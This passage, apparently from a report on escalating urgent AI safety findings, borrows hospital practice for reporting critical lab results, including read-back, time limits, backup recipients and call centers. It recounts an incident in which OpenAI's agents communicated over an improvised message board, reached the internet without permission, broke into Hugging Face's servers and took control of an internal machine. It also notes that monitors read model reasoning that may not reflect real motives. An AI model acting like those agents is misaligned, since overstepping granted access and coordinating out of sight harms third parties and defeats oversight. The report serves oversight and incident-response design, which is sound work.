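| Board-level involvement | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, alongside the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council |

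Other developers have published even less about who is responsible for what. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of 12 companies' frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI, found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. It also scored each company on whether it had an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, three others scored 25 percent, and the median was zero. The reviewers scored published commitments, so a low score may mean that a company has kept its arrangements private. But an outside evaluator with an urgent finding would not be able to see those arrangements either.

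### OpenAI's planned escalation protocol

In the Hugging Face incident, some OpenAI staff had information that did not reach the people who needed it. In late May 2026, an internal team saw one of the company's AI agents using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff investigated related activity and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When responders repaired a compromised server in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

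OpenAI concluded that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Staff can see something odd and still not know which team it belongs to. In its August report, OpenAI therefore announced a protocol for misaligned behavior. The company is adding the protocol to its existing incident plan, and it will have four parts:

- **Triggers:** a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. Examples include trying to get around a security boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, and defeating another organization's security controls.
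- **Escalation:** a process for sorting and passing on reports, whether they come from automated monitors or from employees.
- **Ownership:** a more specific statement of which teams must join the response, including safety and security staff.
- **Decision rights:** clear authority to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, contain the damage, coordinate notices to affected parties, and approve a restart.

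The list of triggers would help with the problem OpenAI had in May. An employee who saw agents coordinating without permission would have to report it, without first working out whether it was a security fault or a curious research result.

The August description was still a plan, and it listed the decisions that someone must have the right to make without saying who would make each one. An evaluator with an urgent concern could not tell from the phrase "relevant security and safety personnel" whom to call. The protocol covers only models' behavior, so a capability finding like the one about Astra still goes through the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could reasonably use the same list of decision rights for both kinds of report, since either may require someone to pause work the night it arrives.

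### One decision-maker or several

A single decision-maker can act quickly, and everyone knows afterwards who was responsible. But that person may be asleep, mistaken, or under pressure to release the model. Sharing the decision reduces reliance on one person's judgment, but the effect depends on whether any member of the group can pause the work alone or all must agree.

Suppose two officials each recognize a real danger 90 percent of the time and wrongly pause work for 10 percent of false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows.

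| Rule for pausing | Real dangers missed | False alarms that stop work |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Either official can pause | 1% | 19% |
| Both must agree to pause | 19% | 1% |

Letting either official pause work, rather than only one, catches a further 9 percent of real dangers and stops work for a further 9 percent of false alarms. Because these percentages are equal, the earlier calculation for reporting a preliminary finding also applies here.

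If missing a real danger does ten times as much harm as a needless pause, either official should have the power to pause once more than about 1 report in 11 is real. If most reports are false, as with the unfiltered monitoring alerts described earlier, giving more people that power mainly causes more interruptions, so the company should filter the alerts first.

The figures are illustrative, and it is optimistic to assume that the two officials' errors are independent. Two executives whose bonuses depend on the same release date may well make the same mistake. A second official helps most when they report to a different person from the first, which is a reason to choose one from outside the product team.

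The safest arrangement is to let one authorized person pause the work but require two people to approve a restart, because a mistaken restart exposes people to the danger again, while a slow one usually only delays the work. OpenAI's plan allows for this by listing approval of a restart as a separate decision right.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether work continues, but there is no published rule for when they disagree. Either of them could stop the work if both must agree to continue, but neither could stop it alone if both must agree to stop. A rule for disagreements would take one sentence to add, and it would matter most when a finding was serious enough for them to disagree.

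OpenAI's process for capability findings is simpler because the leadership alone decides. This makes it clear who is responsible, but the leaders who can reject a warning also bear the commercial cost of accepting it. The board committee is the main check on them, and it can act only if it knows about the warning. One remedy would be for the Safety Advisory Group to send its recommendation to the committee and the leadership at the same time, at least for findings at the highest threshold.

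### A backup for every role

Even a well-chosen recipient will sometimes be unreachable. According to earlier research cited by Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, American laboratories tried to reach someone for an average of 20 minutes for inpatients and 46 minutes for outpatients before giving up. At a hospital with a backup recipient, the caller tries the next person on the list instead.

If each person on a list answers 90 percent of urgent calls, the chance that nobody answers is 10 percent with one person, 1 percent with two, and 0.1 percent with three. These figures again assume independence. A third person adds little if all three executives are at the same product launch or asleep in the same time zone. A company with offices on several continents could choose backups in different time zones.

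The backup also needs the same authority as the person they replace. A deputy who can take the message but can't order a pause only adds another handoff. Anthropic's policy requires the company to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but does not provide for a deputy, and the August description of OpenAI's protocol does not mention backups for individual roles. However, OpenAI is building tools to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

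Reorganizations can break an escalation route that worked the month before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a summary of press reports. Those groups may handle the duties well, but an evaluator with an old contact list would not know whom to tell about a dangerous finding.

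*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported that Google was also due to move about 90 specialists out of DeepMind in September, into the unit that handles public policy and government relations. These specialists assess the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The move could make them more independent of the people building the models. It could also put them further from the people who can stop a training run, which would delay urgent findings. The effect depends largely on whether they can still call those people directly.

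Hospitals have less trouble reaching the right person after staff changes, because a ward keeps the same telephone number. An AI company could give each role a permanent number that reaches whoever is on duty. It could call each number every month, and after every reorganization, to check that someone with the right authority answers.

### How outside evaluators reach the company

Outside evaluators have a harder time telling the right person than employees do, because they may not know who runs which team. OpenAI's incident plan accepts reports from outsiders through channels that include support tickets and reporting forms. These suit a member of the public who has noticed something strange, but an evaluator who has found a dangerous capability should not have to wait in a support queue.

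OpenAI may also ask independent experts to help the Safety Advisory Group judge whether a proposed deployment is safe. This brings their opinion close to the decision, but the company chooses when to ask for it. Once the urgent part of the Hugging Face incident was over, OpenAI worked with two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

Anthropic has the more detailed rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. In a full review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. They must have no financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve their selection. The trust can also request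 a review.

These are strong protections for a reviewer's independence, but they concern a report that Anthropic has already written and sent out. They don't help an outside tester who discovers something new.

To avoid the Chinese laboratories' problem of missing contact details, the contract between the company and the evaluator could name, before testing starts, a person responsible for receiving findings who can pause work, a backup with the same authority, and a contact on the board or its safety committee in case neither responds. The contract should also state which findings the evaluator must report immediately. No company has published such a contract, so this too is an inference from medicine.

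### Getting past a manager who blocks a report

A backup recipient helps when the first one is absent, but not when a manager receives the report and decides not to pass it on, or tells the evaluator to soften the conclusion. Staff also need a way to reach someone the manager doesn't control.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy itself, either anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports, and hears promptly about any that are substantiated and involve a material safety risk.

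In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could help an evaluator who is uneasy but unsure of the rules. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's general *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, includes an anonymous hotline.

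Channels for misconduct complaints are poorly suited to urgent findings. An evaluator whose manager wants "one more week of testing" may not think anyone has broken a rule, and an investigation could take longer than the week. A faster channel would let the evaluator send the finding to the next person in line, with a copy to the manager, without accusing anyone. It would help if company rules treated this as a normal step whenever a report went unanswered for a stated time.

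Legal protection matters when the whole company is reluctant to act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a danger, if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

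An employee has this protection if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The first condition may be hard to meet when an evaluation finds only that a capability can't be ruled out, since the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the danger is real.

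The second may be easier, because the act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. SaferAI's review notes that a violation can cost a company up to $1 million, though it remains unclear what counts as one. A precise escalation rule strengthens an evaluator's legal position. If a framework states that a named officer must hear of a possible threshold crossing within a day, the evaluator can easily show that this did not happen, which is much harder if the framework says only that findings will be escalated "as appropriate".

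The California act protects employees but not outside evaluators. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, also protects contractors and people who work for them. An outside evaluator in California would need similar protection written into the contract, including a promise that the company will not withdraw future work because the evaluator made a report in good faith.

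## How fast the report must arrive

The person responsible for acting on a report needs it while there is still time to act. Hospitals set time limits for reporting, but these usually cover only part of the patient's wait, so staff can meet them while the patient is still in danger.

### Four clocks

Four intervals separate the start of a danger from the response to it. The AI column is inferred from how hospitals divide the process.

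| Interval | In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | A patient's potassium rises, and later a laboratory measures it | A model gains an ability or breaks a rule, and later a test or monitor picks it up |
| Detection to verification | Staff repeat the test or check the specimen | Staff look for a faulty test or a false alarm |
| Result to notification | Staff reach a nurse or doctor | Staff reach someone who can pause the work |
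| Notification to action | The doctor starts treatment | That person pauses the work |

Health Imaging's *In the Nick of Time* lists recommendations from the Joint Commission's journal to set one time limit for reporting a test result after the test is ordered, and another for telling the patient once the result is available.

The telephone call is often the shortest part of the wait for a critical result. *Notification of critical results* (Valenstein, Wagar and colleagues, 2008) studied 3,545 notifications at 121 laboratories for the College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body that also accredits laboratories. In the median laboratory, staff notified someone five minutes after testing was complete and 56.5 minutes after the specimen was collected.

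Treatment takes longer. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* (Davids, Zemlin and Kruger, 2024) cites earlier research in which the median time to treatment was two and a half hours. If a nurse draws blood at 9:00, then on these figures the result is ready at about 9:52 and the laboratory calls at 9:57. Treatment begins at about 12:20 if the two and a half hours start when the result is ready.

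The laboratory easily met a 15-minute limit, but the patient waited more than three hours for treatment. Calling in one minute instead of five would bring treatment forward by four minutes at most. The figures come from different hospitals, so this timeline is only an illustration.

When a time limit starts matters as much as how long it is. The Pakistani laboratory in *Critical insights* allows 30 minutes from when staff verify a result. It reports meeting that limit for 99.82 percent of critical results, although the rate appears to be 99.6 percent based on its own counts. At Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, Davids and colleagues found that the average time from registering a specimen to calling about the result ranged from 71 to 363 minutes. A laboratory could take six hours from registration to the call and still meet a 30-minute limit that starts at verification.

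Reordering the steps can save more time than hurrying the call. About half of the laboratories in the CAP study called before they released the result from their computer system. According to CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008), these laboratories took an average of 11 minutes less from collection to notification. An evaluator could likewise call before writing the full report.

### Limits in medical guidance

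In 2005 a Massachusetts coalition for preventing medical errors published recommendations for reporting urgent results. *Patient safety alert*, an article on hospital practice, describes their three color categories. Red results are dangerous, yellow ones don't need action within an hour, and orange ones fall in between. A radiology talk covered in Health Imaging's *Communicating critical results requires improved measures* set a time limit for each of these colors.

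*The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) is British guidance written for the Royal College of Pathologists as a starting point for local agreements. It has two levels of urgency, and the time limit can depend on where the patient is. For very low magnesium, the laboratory should call within two hours if the patient is under hospital care, but it has 24 hours if the patient is under a family doctor's care and the result arrives outside office hours.

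Other guidance sets a single limit or a range. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, studying the hospital in Palma, used bands from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, an American standards body. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* measure the time from when the laboratory releases its report. *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit* (Paxton, 2008) reports the limit that the CAP study suggested as reasonable.

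| Guidance | Most urgent results | Less urgent results |
|---|---|---|
| American standards body, in Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues | Under 15 minutes is timely, and over 60 is inappropriate | No separate limit |
| CAP study, in Paxton | 15 minutes | No separate limit |
| Croatian *National recommendations* | 30 minutes | No separate limit |
| Radiology colors, in Health Imaging | 60 minutes | 3 hours for orange, 3 days for yellow |
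| British guidance, in Croal and Godber | 2 hours | 24 hours |

Pathologists who examine tissue follow a looser schedule. A consensus statement published by Guideline Central (2011), a website that collects medical guidelines, recommends a separate policy for their urgent diagnoses, with a different time frame. ProAssurance's *Develop a policy for timely diagnoses communication to facilitate prompt treatment* explains that a strict limit may miss the main problem, because most harm in this field comes from diagnoses that are never communicated, and much less from late ones.

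Like the Joint Commission, federal regulators and CAP let each institution set its own time limit, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP). Some laboratories set none. *Critical values notification* (Imoh, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 survey of Nigerian laboratories that found 69 that reported critical results urgently. Of these, 40 had no time limit, 16 did not answer the question, and 13 gave a limit, of which 30 minutes was the most common.

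### What the limits rest on

These limits range from 15 minutes to two hours, though the results they cover may all be life-threatening. Most of the evidence behind them shows how fast laboratories can work. Paul Valenstein told Paxton that before the CAP study, laboratory directors had no sense of what was possible or reasonable. The study suggested 15 minutes because it found that most laboratories were already faster.

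Chinese researchers reasoned similarly. Fei and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of laboratories could report 90 percent of their critical values within 25 minutes, and proposed 25 minutes as a suitable limit. A limit based on what most laboratories can do helps identify unusually slow ones, but it can't be used to judge whether patients need the call sooner. The radiology colors and the British levels are instead based on expert judgment about how urgently different results need action.

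A limit based on patients' needs would start from how quickly their risk grows. Valenstein gave Paxton some rare figures of this kind. At one large hospital, 4 percent of patients with a potassium level of 6.2 died within 24 hours, compared with 1 percent of those with a level of 5. At that rate, a 15-minute delay would lead to one additional death for every 3,200 patients with the higher level, and a two-hour delay to one for every 400. This estimate assumes that potassium caused the whole difference, that treatment would have prevented it, and that the risk was even throughout the day.

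The assumptions are generous, because patients with high potassium often have other serious illnesses. Still, the estimate suggests that a delay of several hours matters and that arguing about seconds is pointless. Valenstein similarly criticized "vociferous arguing over minutes".

### Why medians hide dangerous delays

Hospitals often summarize their speed as a median, the middle value when the times are sorted. The median stays the same no matter how late the slowest reports are. If staff answered 51 of 100 reports within a minute and never answered the other 49, the median would still be under a minute.

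*Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,639 reports from one Chinese hospital in 2023 and measured how long clinical staff took to acknowledge each one on the hospital's computer system. The median was 35 seconds, but 536 reports, about three every two days, went unacknowledged for more than an hour.

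| Department | Median | Over 15 minutes | Over 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hematology outpatient clinic | 27 seconds | 6.39% | 2.51% |
| Emergency department | 37 seconds | 9.53% | 2.15% |
| Pediatric internal medicine ward | 64 seconds | 1.03% | 0% |
| Whole hospital | 35 seconds | 5.43% | 1.00% |

A manager who compared departments only by median reporting time would try to fix the wrong one. The pediatric ward had the slowest median of the departments listed, but none of its 583 reports took more than an hour. The hematology clinic had one of the fastest medians but the highest share of reports that took more than an hour.

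Even these figures may be too favorable, because He and colleagues included only reports with a recorded acknowledgement time, which leaves out any report that nobody acknowledged. They also had no consistent record of what doctors did next, so a fast acknowledgement does not show that the patient was treated quickly.

A median viewing time can leave out many results, as it did in the Cape Town study. Clinicians viewed only 1,681 of 2,451 critical results on the computer system within 24 hours. The median time to view a result ranged from 80 to 198 minutes across the wards, but Davids and colleagues calculated it only from results viewed within a day, which excluded the other 31 percent.

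Some of those doctors may have acted on a telephone call without opening the computer record, and many also had results from bedside tests. In a review of 120 patients' records, 82 showed no change in treatment after the laboratory's report. The missing 31 percent is therefore strong evidence of a gap in the record but weaker evidence of delayed care.

A better measure is the share of reports that miss the limit, with unanswered reports counted as late. *Critical insights* cites an earlier study of a laboratory that met its 15-minute target for 86.9 percent of critical results, so about one in eight was late. In China, Fei and colleagues found that more than half of laboratories reported no late calls, but in the worst 5 percent of laboratories, at least 22.7 percent of inpatients' critical values missed the laboratory's limit.

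Scotland's laboratories used a target of this kind for high potassium, which was to communicate 97 percent of results above 6.5 within two hours. ACB's *Audit of critical potassium results*, from September 2015, found that most participating laboratories met it. An AI company will have too few urgent findings for percentages to mean much, so it could instead record all four intervals for every case and investigate each late one.

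### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August 2026 OpenAI announced two time limits for its new monitoring system. They apply to concerning behavior by models, so they would not cover a capability finding like the one about Astra.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the highest-priority alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If those staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

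In June, on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Under the second rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, and staff need evidence to let a run continue. OpenAI also notifies people before the alert is verified, while many medical laboratories verify a result before they call.

The rule still depends on someone responding. OpenAI is building tools that would end the evaluation by default when a page goes unanswered, without anyone making a decision.

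Neither 30-minute limit covers the time between a model's first unauthorized action and its detection, and neither starts if a monitor misses the activity. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

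Anthropic's published schedule for Risk Reports is measured in weeks and months, which suits a planned review but is too slow when a model is attacking someone's computers. Laws set separate deadlines for reporting to governments.

### Working back from the time to harm

An AI company can calculate its limits from the time a danger takes to cause serious harm. Let *H* be that time and *M* a safety margin. The four intervals must fit into what remains:

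detection + verification + notification + action ≤ *H* − *M*.

The Hugging Face incident is a fast case. OpenAI says its agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If *H* is 13 hours and half of it is kept as a margin because the next incident may be faster, six and a half hours remain.

OpenAI's limits allow 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for checking it. If stopping the run takes another 30 minutes, the whole response takes an hour and a half. That leaves five hours for the monitors to detect the activity.

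The July response alone would have used most of the six and a half hours. A security tool raised an alert on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained full control of an underlying machine in OpenAI's research systems. The alert came six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended, so checking the alert faster could not have prevented the break-in.

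Detection was therefore the larger problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident, so it may be optimistic, but even a much shorter warning would have left enough time to respond.

An earlier trigger also gives people more time to respond. The agents reached the public internet early on July 8, more than three days before they first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm triggered by the escape would have given people days to respond, rather than the hours they would have had if the later spread had triggered it.

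The same limits would fail if a future model moved ten times as fast. Thirteen hours would become 78 minutes, and OpenAI's response could take 90 minutes even if detection were instant. For an attack at that speed, the system would have to pause the run automatically and let people investigate afterward.

Some harm happens too quickly for even a fast report to prevent it. On July 11, one of Hugging Face's servers disclosed confidential information three minutes after an agent uploaded a malicious file. Only containment that keeps a model away from other people's systems can reliably prevent such harm.

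### A slower finding in a secured model

A finding about an unreleased model can allow much more time. OpenAI tracks biological capabilities because they can reduce barriers to creating and using weapons. Suppose evaluators cannot rule out such a capability in a model that only a few employees can use, in a secured environment. Before the model could contribute to an attack, someone would have to misuse it, steal it or get access after release, and would probably also need materials and laboratory skill.

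The report must arrive early enough for the company to act before more people get access to the model. If outside testers will get access in ten days and the company needs seven to add safeguards, three days remain to verify the finding, report it and decide what to do. Telling executives within 24 hours leaves two days to consult experts. If the testers are due to get access the next morning, the evaluator should call someone that night.

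The default action is also less disruptive, because if nobody decides in time, the company can postpone the testers' access while its own research continues. This works only if the model is as secure as the company believes, since someone could steal it and begin misusing it without the company noticing.

The British guidance treats the same blood result differently depending on where the patient is, and an AI company could do the same with a finding. The table suggests limits for the severity levels set out earlier. These limits are illustrations based on the calculations above, and no study has tested them.

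| Level | Tell the recipient within | Decide within | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The next regular report | No limit | Work continues |
| Early warning | 3 days | 2 weeks | The safety body takes over the decision |
| Possible crossing, model secured | 24 hours | 3 days, or before access widens if that is sooner | Nobody new gets access |
| Possible crossing, required safeguards missing | 1 hour | 1 hour | The affected work pauses |
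| Active incident | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | The run stops automatically |

The time limit for reporting an early warning is loose because the company has set the trigger for it well below the dangerous level. If safeguards take two months to build, a three-day delay uses about 5 percent of that time. A report of an active incident must arrive within 30 minutes, and the company should shorten that limit as models get faster.

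### The cost of false pauses

Short time limits make people act before they are sure, so some pauses will be unnecessary. In the earlier monitoring example, a second check cut false alarms from 300 a month to three. If each of the three stopped one run for four hours, the company would lose 12 hours of running time a month. Without the second check, it would lose 1,200 hours across its runs, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule.

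By comparison, OpenAI's two-week training pause lasted 336 hours, the same as 28 months of false pauses at 12 hours a month, and it affected more than one run. A faster response would not have saved all of that time, because OpenAI also used the pause to strengthen research systems that needed the work anyway. Even so, a few short pauses seem to do little harm compared with missing one serious incident.

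A pause loses computing time and can also interrupt safety research and the evaluations that would show whether a model is dangerous. A narrow pause that stops one run or cuts off its access to tools disrupts less of this work than a company-wide halt.

Staff may also feel pressure to call an alert false just before the 30 minutes end. OpenAI's requirement that they show this "conclusively" is a useful safeguard, especially if they have to record their evidence. This requirement also means ambiguous alerts will often lead to a pause, so the company needs a quick way to restart harmless work.

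After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its workloads one by one before letting them resume. That was reasonable after a real break-in, but doing it after every false alarm would delay a lot of work. Faster restarts would justify pausing on weaker evidence. If they cut the loss from a false pause to a quarter of its original size, the 9 percent threshold from the earlier formula would fall to about 2.4 percent.

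## Confirming that the report was understood and acted on

A report can reach someone and still not help the patient. A safety bulletin from the Royal College of Pathologists describes a patient with sepsis and a dangerously high potassium level of 6.9. Laboratory staff rang the admissions unit twice in three hours, but the lines were engaged. After four hours they reached a nurse, but by then the patient had moved to another ward, and nobody passed the result on. A junior doctor happened to spot it, and the patient came to no harm. If the laboratory had counted only completed calls, it would have recorded this one as a success.

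Hospitals guard against such failures with read-back and closed-loop communication. In read-back, the recipient repeats the message so that the sender can check it was heard correctly. This takes seconds and catches errors. Closed-loop communication keeps the report open and sends reminders until the recipient responds, but its effectiveness depends more on how people use it.

### How read-back works

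AHRQ's *Tool*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives an example with three steps:

1. A team member calls out that a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 90/60 to 80/48.
2. A colleague repeats both readings.
3. The first person confirms that they are correct.

A busy caller can easily skip the last step. But if the caller hangs up without listening to the numbers being read back, no one will correct any that were misheard.

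At Baystate, the Massachusetts health system, the person who takes a laboratory call gives a name or staff number, then reads back the patient's name, the test, the value and the units, according to Relias Media. The technician records who took the call and when, and that the recipient read the result back. The value can't be interpreted without the units. Lundberg's patient had a fatal glucose level of 6 milligrams per deciliter, but 6 millimoles per liter, the unit many countries use, is close to normal.

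AHRQ warns that people may not read emails and text messages promptly, and that typing errors or autocorrect can change what a message means. An AI evaluator with an urgent finding should therefore speak to the recipient, even if they send a written report at the same time.

### Errors that read-back catches

*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports the errors found at three health care organizations when laboratory staff asked the people who took critical results by telephone to repeat them. The read-backs exposed 29 errors in 822 calls, a rate of 3.5 percent, and the callers corrected them. Physicians had the highest error rate, with six errors in 95 calls, but six errors are too few to show that physicians are more likely than others to mishear results.

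Asking for and hearing the read-back took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about three hours for all 822 calls and six minutes for each error corrected. The hospital in Palma reported about 4,100 critical results by phone in 2017. At the same error rate, recipients there would have misunderstood about 145 of them without read-back.

The study counted errors but not injuries, so it can't show how many patients would have received the wrong treatment. Some errors would have been harmless, and doctors might have noticed others when they read the written result.

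People can also misunderstand what a result means. In another case from the Royal College of Pathologists, a pathologist telephoned an urgent kidney biopsy report to a very busy trainee. The pathologist said the biopsy was worrisome but did not meet the formal criteria for rejection, in which the body attacks a transplanted organ. The trainee wrote down "no evidence of rejection". The pathologist asked to hear what the trainee had written, and corrected it.

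An AI evaluator who reports that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" faces the same risk. A tired executive could easily remember this as "they found no evidence of it" and do the opposite of what they should.

Repeating information may also help people remember it. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 88 simulated emergencies in which nurses and assistants had information that an arriving anesthetist lacked. The researchers watched recordings to see whether the anesthetist repeated each item, gave some other reply or said nothing. Anesthetists were more likely to know the items they had repeated. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use read-back, so the anesthetists may have repeated the items they were already paying most attention to.

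Read-back can't correct a result that was wrong before the call, and a recipient can repeat a sentence without understanding it. A potassium value needs to be repeated exactly, but the recipient of an AI finding should also explain in their own words what it means and what they have to decide.

### How often staff read results back

American laboratories report high rates of read-back. In the College of American Pathologists study of 121 laboratories, 96 percent of calls included a read-back, according to *Critical insights*. In Nigeria, Imoh and colleagues found that only 9 of the 38 laboratories that telephoned critical results used read-back.

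*Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals* (ALFadhalah, Al Mudaf and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 559 laboratory staff at five hospitals in Kuwait. About 79 percent said that their laboratory's policy required read-back, but the share ranged from 36 to 92 percent across the hospitals. Staff at the lowest-scoring hospital disagreed about whether read-back was required, although its 14 laboratory units may have had different policies.

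A written policy does not guarantee that staff will follow it. According to Relias Media, chart audits at Louisiana State University's hospital in Shreveport found that staff did not always read results back. Baystate considered having its computer system block a result until the technician entered a comment confirming the read-back. The block would remind the technician at the right moment, but a hurried technician could still enter the comment without doing the read-back.

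The caller also has to reach the right person first. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues studied what happened when staff first called the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record, instead of the doctor who had admitted the patient. The share of critical values without a successful read-back within five minutes fell from 49.5 to 31.3 percent. The share without one within 30 minutes did not change significantly, so the new rule sped up many calls but didn't solve the hardest cases.

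By inference, an AI evaluator should first call the executive responsible for the model this week, who may not be the one who approved the project six months ago.

### Trials of automated alerts

A computer can page a doctor without waiting for a technician to call. *Improving response to critical laboratory results with automation* (Kuperman, 1999) reports a randomized trial of such a system at a large academic hospital. The system checked patients' laboratory results and medications for 12 dangerous conditions. It paged the covering doctor about 94 occurrences of these conditions and sent no page about the 98 in the comparison group.

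Doctors ordered appropriate treatment after a median of 1.0 hour when they were paged and 1.6 hours when they were not. The mean fell only from 4.6 to 4.1 hours with paging, so some patients still waited far longer than the typical patient. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long the dangerous condition lasted or in the number of adverse events.

Edward Etchells and colleagues published a randomized trial of a similar paging system in 2010. *Effectiveness of Automated Notification and Customer Service Call Centers*, a review by Liebow, Derzon and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, includes it. The trial covered 165 critical values from 108 patients. Doctors wrote an order after a median of 16 minutes with automatic paging and 39.5 minutes with the usual method, but the difference was not statistically significant. If paging made no difference,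 a gap at least this big would still turn up by chance in about a third of such trials.

The next system also offered treatment advice, which doctors could open on a smartphone or the hospital's internal network. *Real-time automated paging and decision support for critical laboratory abnormalities* (Etchells, Adhikari and colleagues, 2011) reports on its staged introduction at two hospitals, covering 498 abnormal results in 271 patients. The people who judged the outcomes did not know whether the system had been on.

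Doctors carried out a median of 50 percent of the possible clinical actions whether the system was on or off. Adverse events followed 67 of 164 results (41 percent) within 48 hours when it was on and 112 of 334 (34 percent) when it was off, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes* also found no clear benefit to patients from faster technology. A large teaching hospital had replaced manual reporting of critical blood-clotting results with automatic text messages, but there was no significant difference in major bleeding among patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots.

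### Why the trials disagree

Kuperman measured how soon doctors ordered treatment, while the 2011 study measured how much of the appropriate care they gave. Paging a doctor can speed up the first order without changing how many of the needed steps the doctor completes. The trials were also small. With fewer than 200 alerts, Kuperman could have missed a modest reduction in adverse events.

An automatic page seems to help most when the doctor would otherwise hear nothing. Kuperman found a larger effect for conditions that fell outside the laboratory's own criteria for urgent reporting. In the 2010 trial, laboratory staff were already reporting the comparison group's critical values, which left less time to save.

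Sometimes the doctor already knows the result before the report arrives. Davids and colleagues found that doctors in Cape Town acknowledged automatic text messages no faster than telephone calls, and many had already acted on bedside tests.

Tan, Lai and colleagues suggested another explanation in *Not all critical laboratory values are equally urgent to physicians*, a letter about the 2010 trial. The trial combined results for potassium, sodium, hemoglobin and other tests, and they doubted that doctors treat all such alerts equally. If paging sped up the response to one kind of result but not the others, the overall figure could hide the benefit.

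An AI company with a reliable on-call list may therefore gain little from a faster pager. It would probably gain more from automatic alerts about results that nobody would otherwise report, such as a score that jumps suddenly but stays below the threshold. The 2011 study also suggests that general advice is not enough to make people act, which is a reason to ask the recipient for one specific decision.

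### Giving someone the job of finding the recipient

Call centers are simpler and have stronger evidence behind them. In some hospitals, call center staff find the responsible caregiver so that laboratory workers can return to their tests.

At Geisinger, an American health system, a call center with the equivalent of 21 full-time staff raised the share of critical results acknowledged within 30 minutes from 50 to 95.5 percent. Liebow and colleagues reported that another call center cut the average time to receive a result from 38 minutes to 10. They recommended call centers but made no recommendation for or against automated alerts, because only one of the four studies of alerts was good quality.

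They also calculated how often each method would be faster than ordinary reporting, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For two critical values picked at random, an automated alert would arrive before a manual report about 62 percent of the time, and a call-center report would arrive first about 89 percent of the time.

Most of the call-center studies were unpublished. Several compared one period with another, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the results. The studies measured how quickly the message arrived, not whether patients recovered.

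Few AI companies have enough urgent findings to justify a dedicated call center. But a security desk staffed day and night could try each number on the list while the evaluator prepares the report. The evaluator should then join the call and do the read-back, because Liebow and colleagues note that call-center staff may be unable to answer a caregiver's questions.

### Keeping a report open until someone responds

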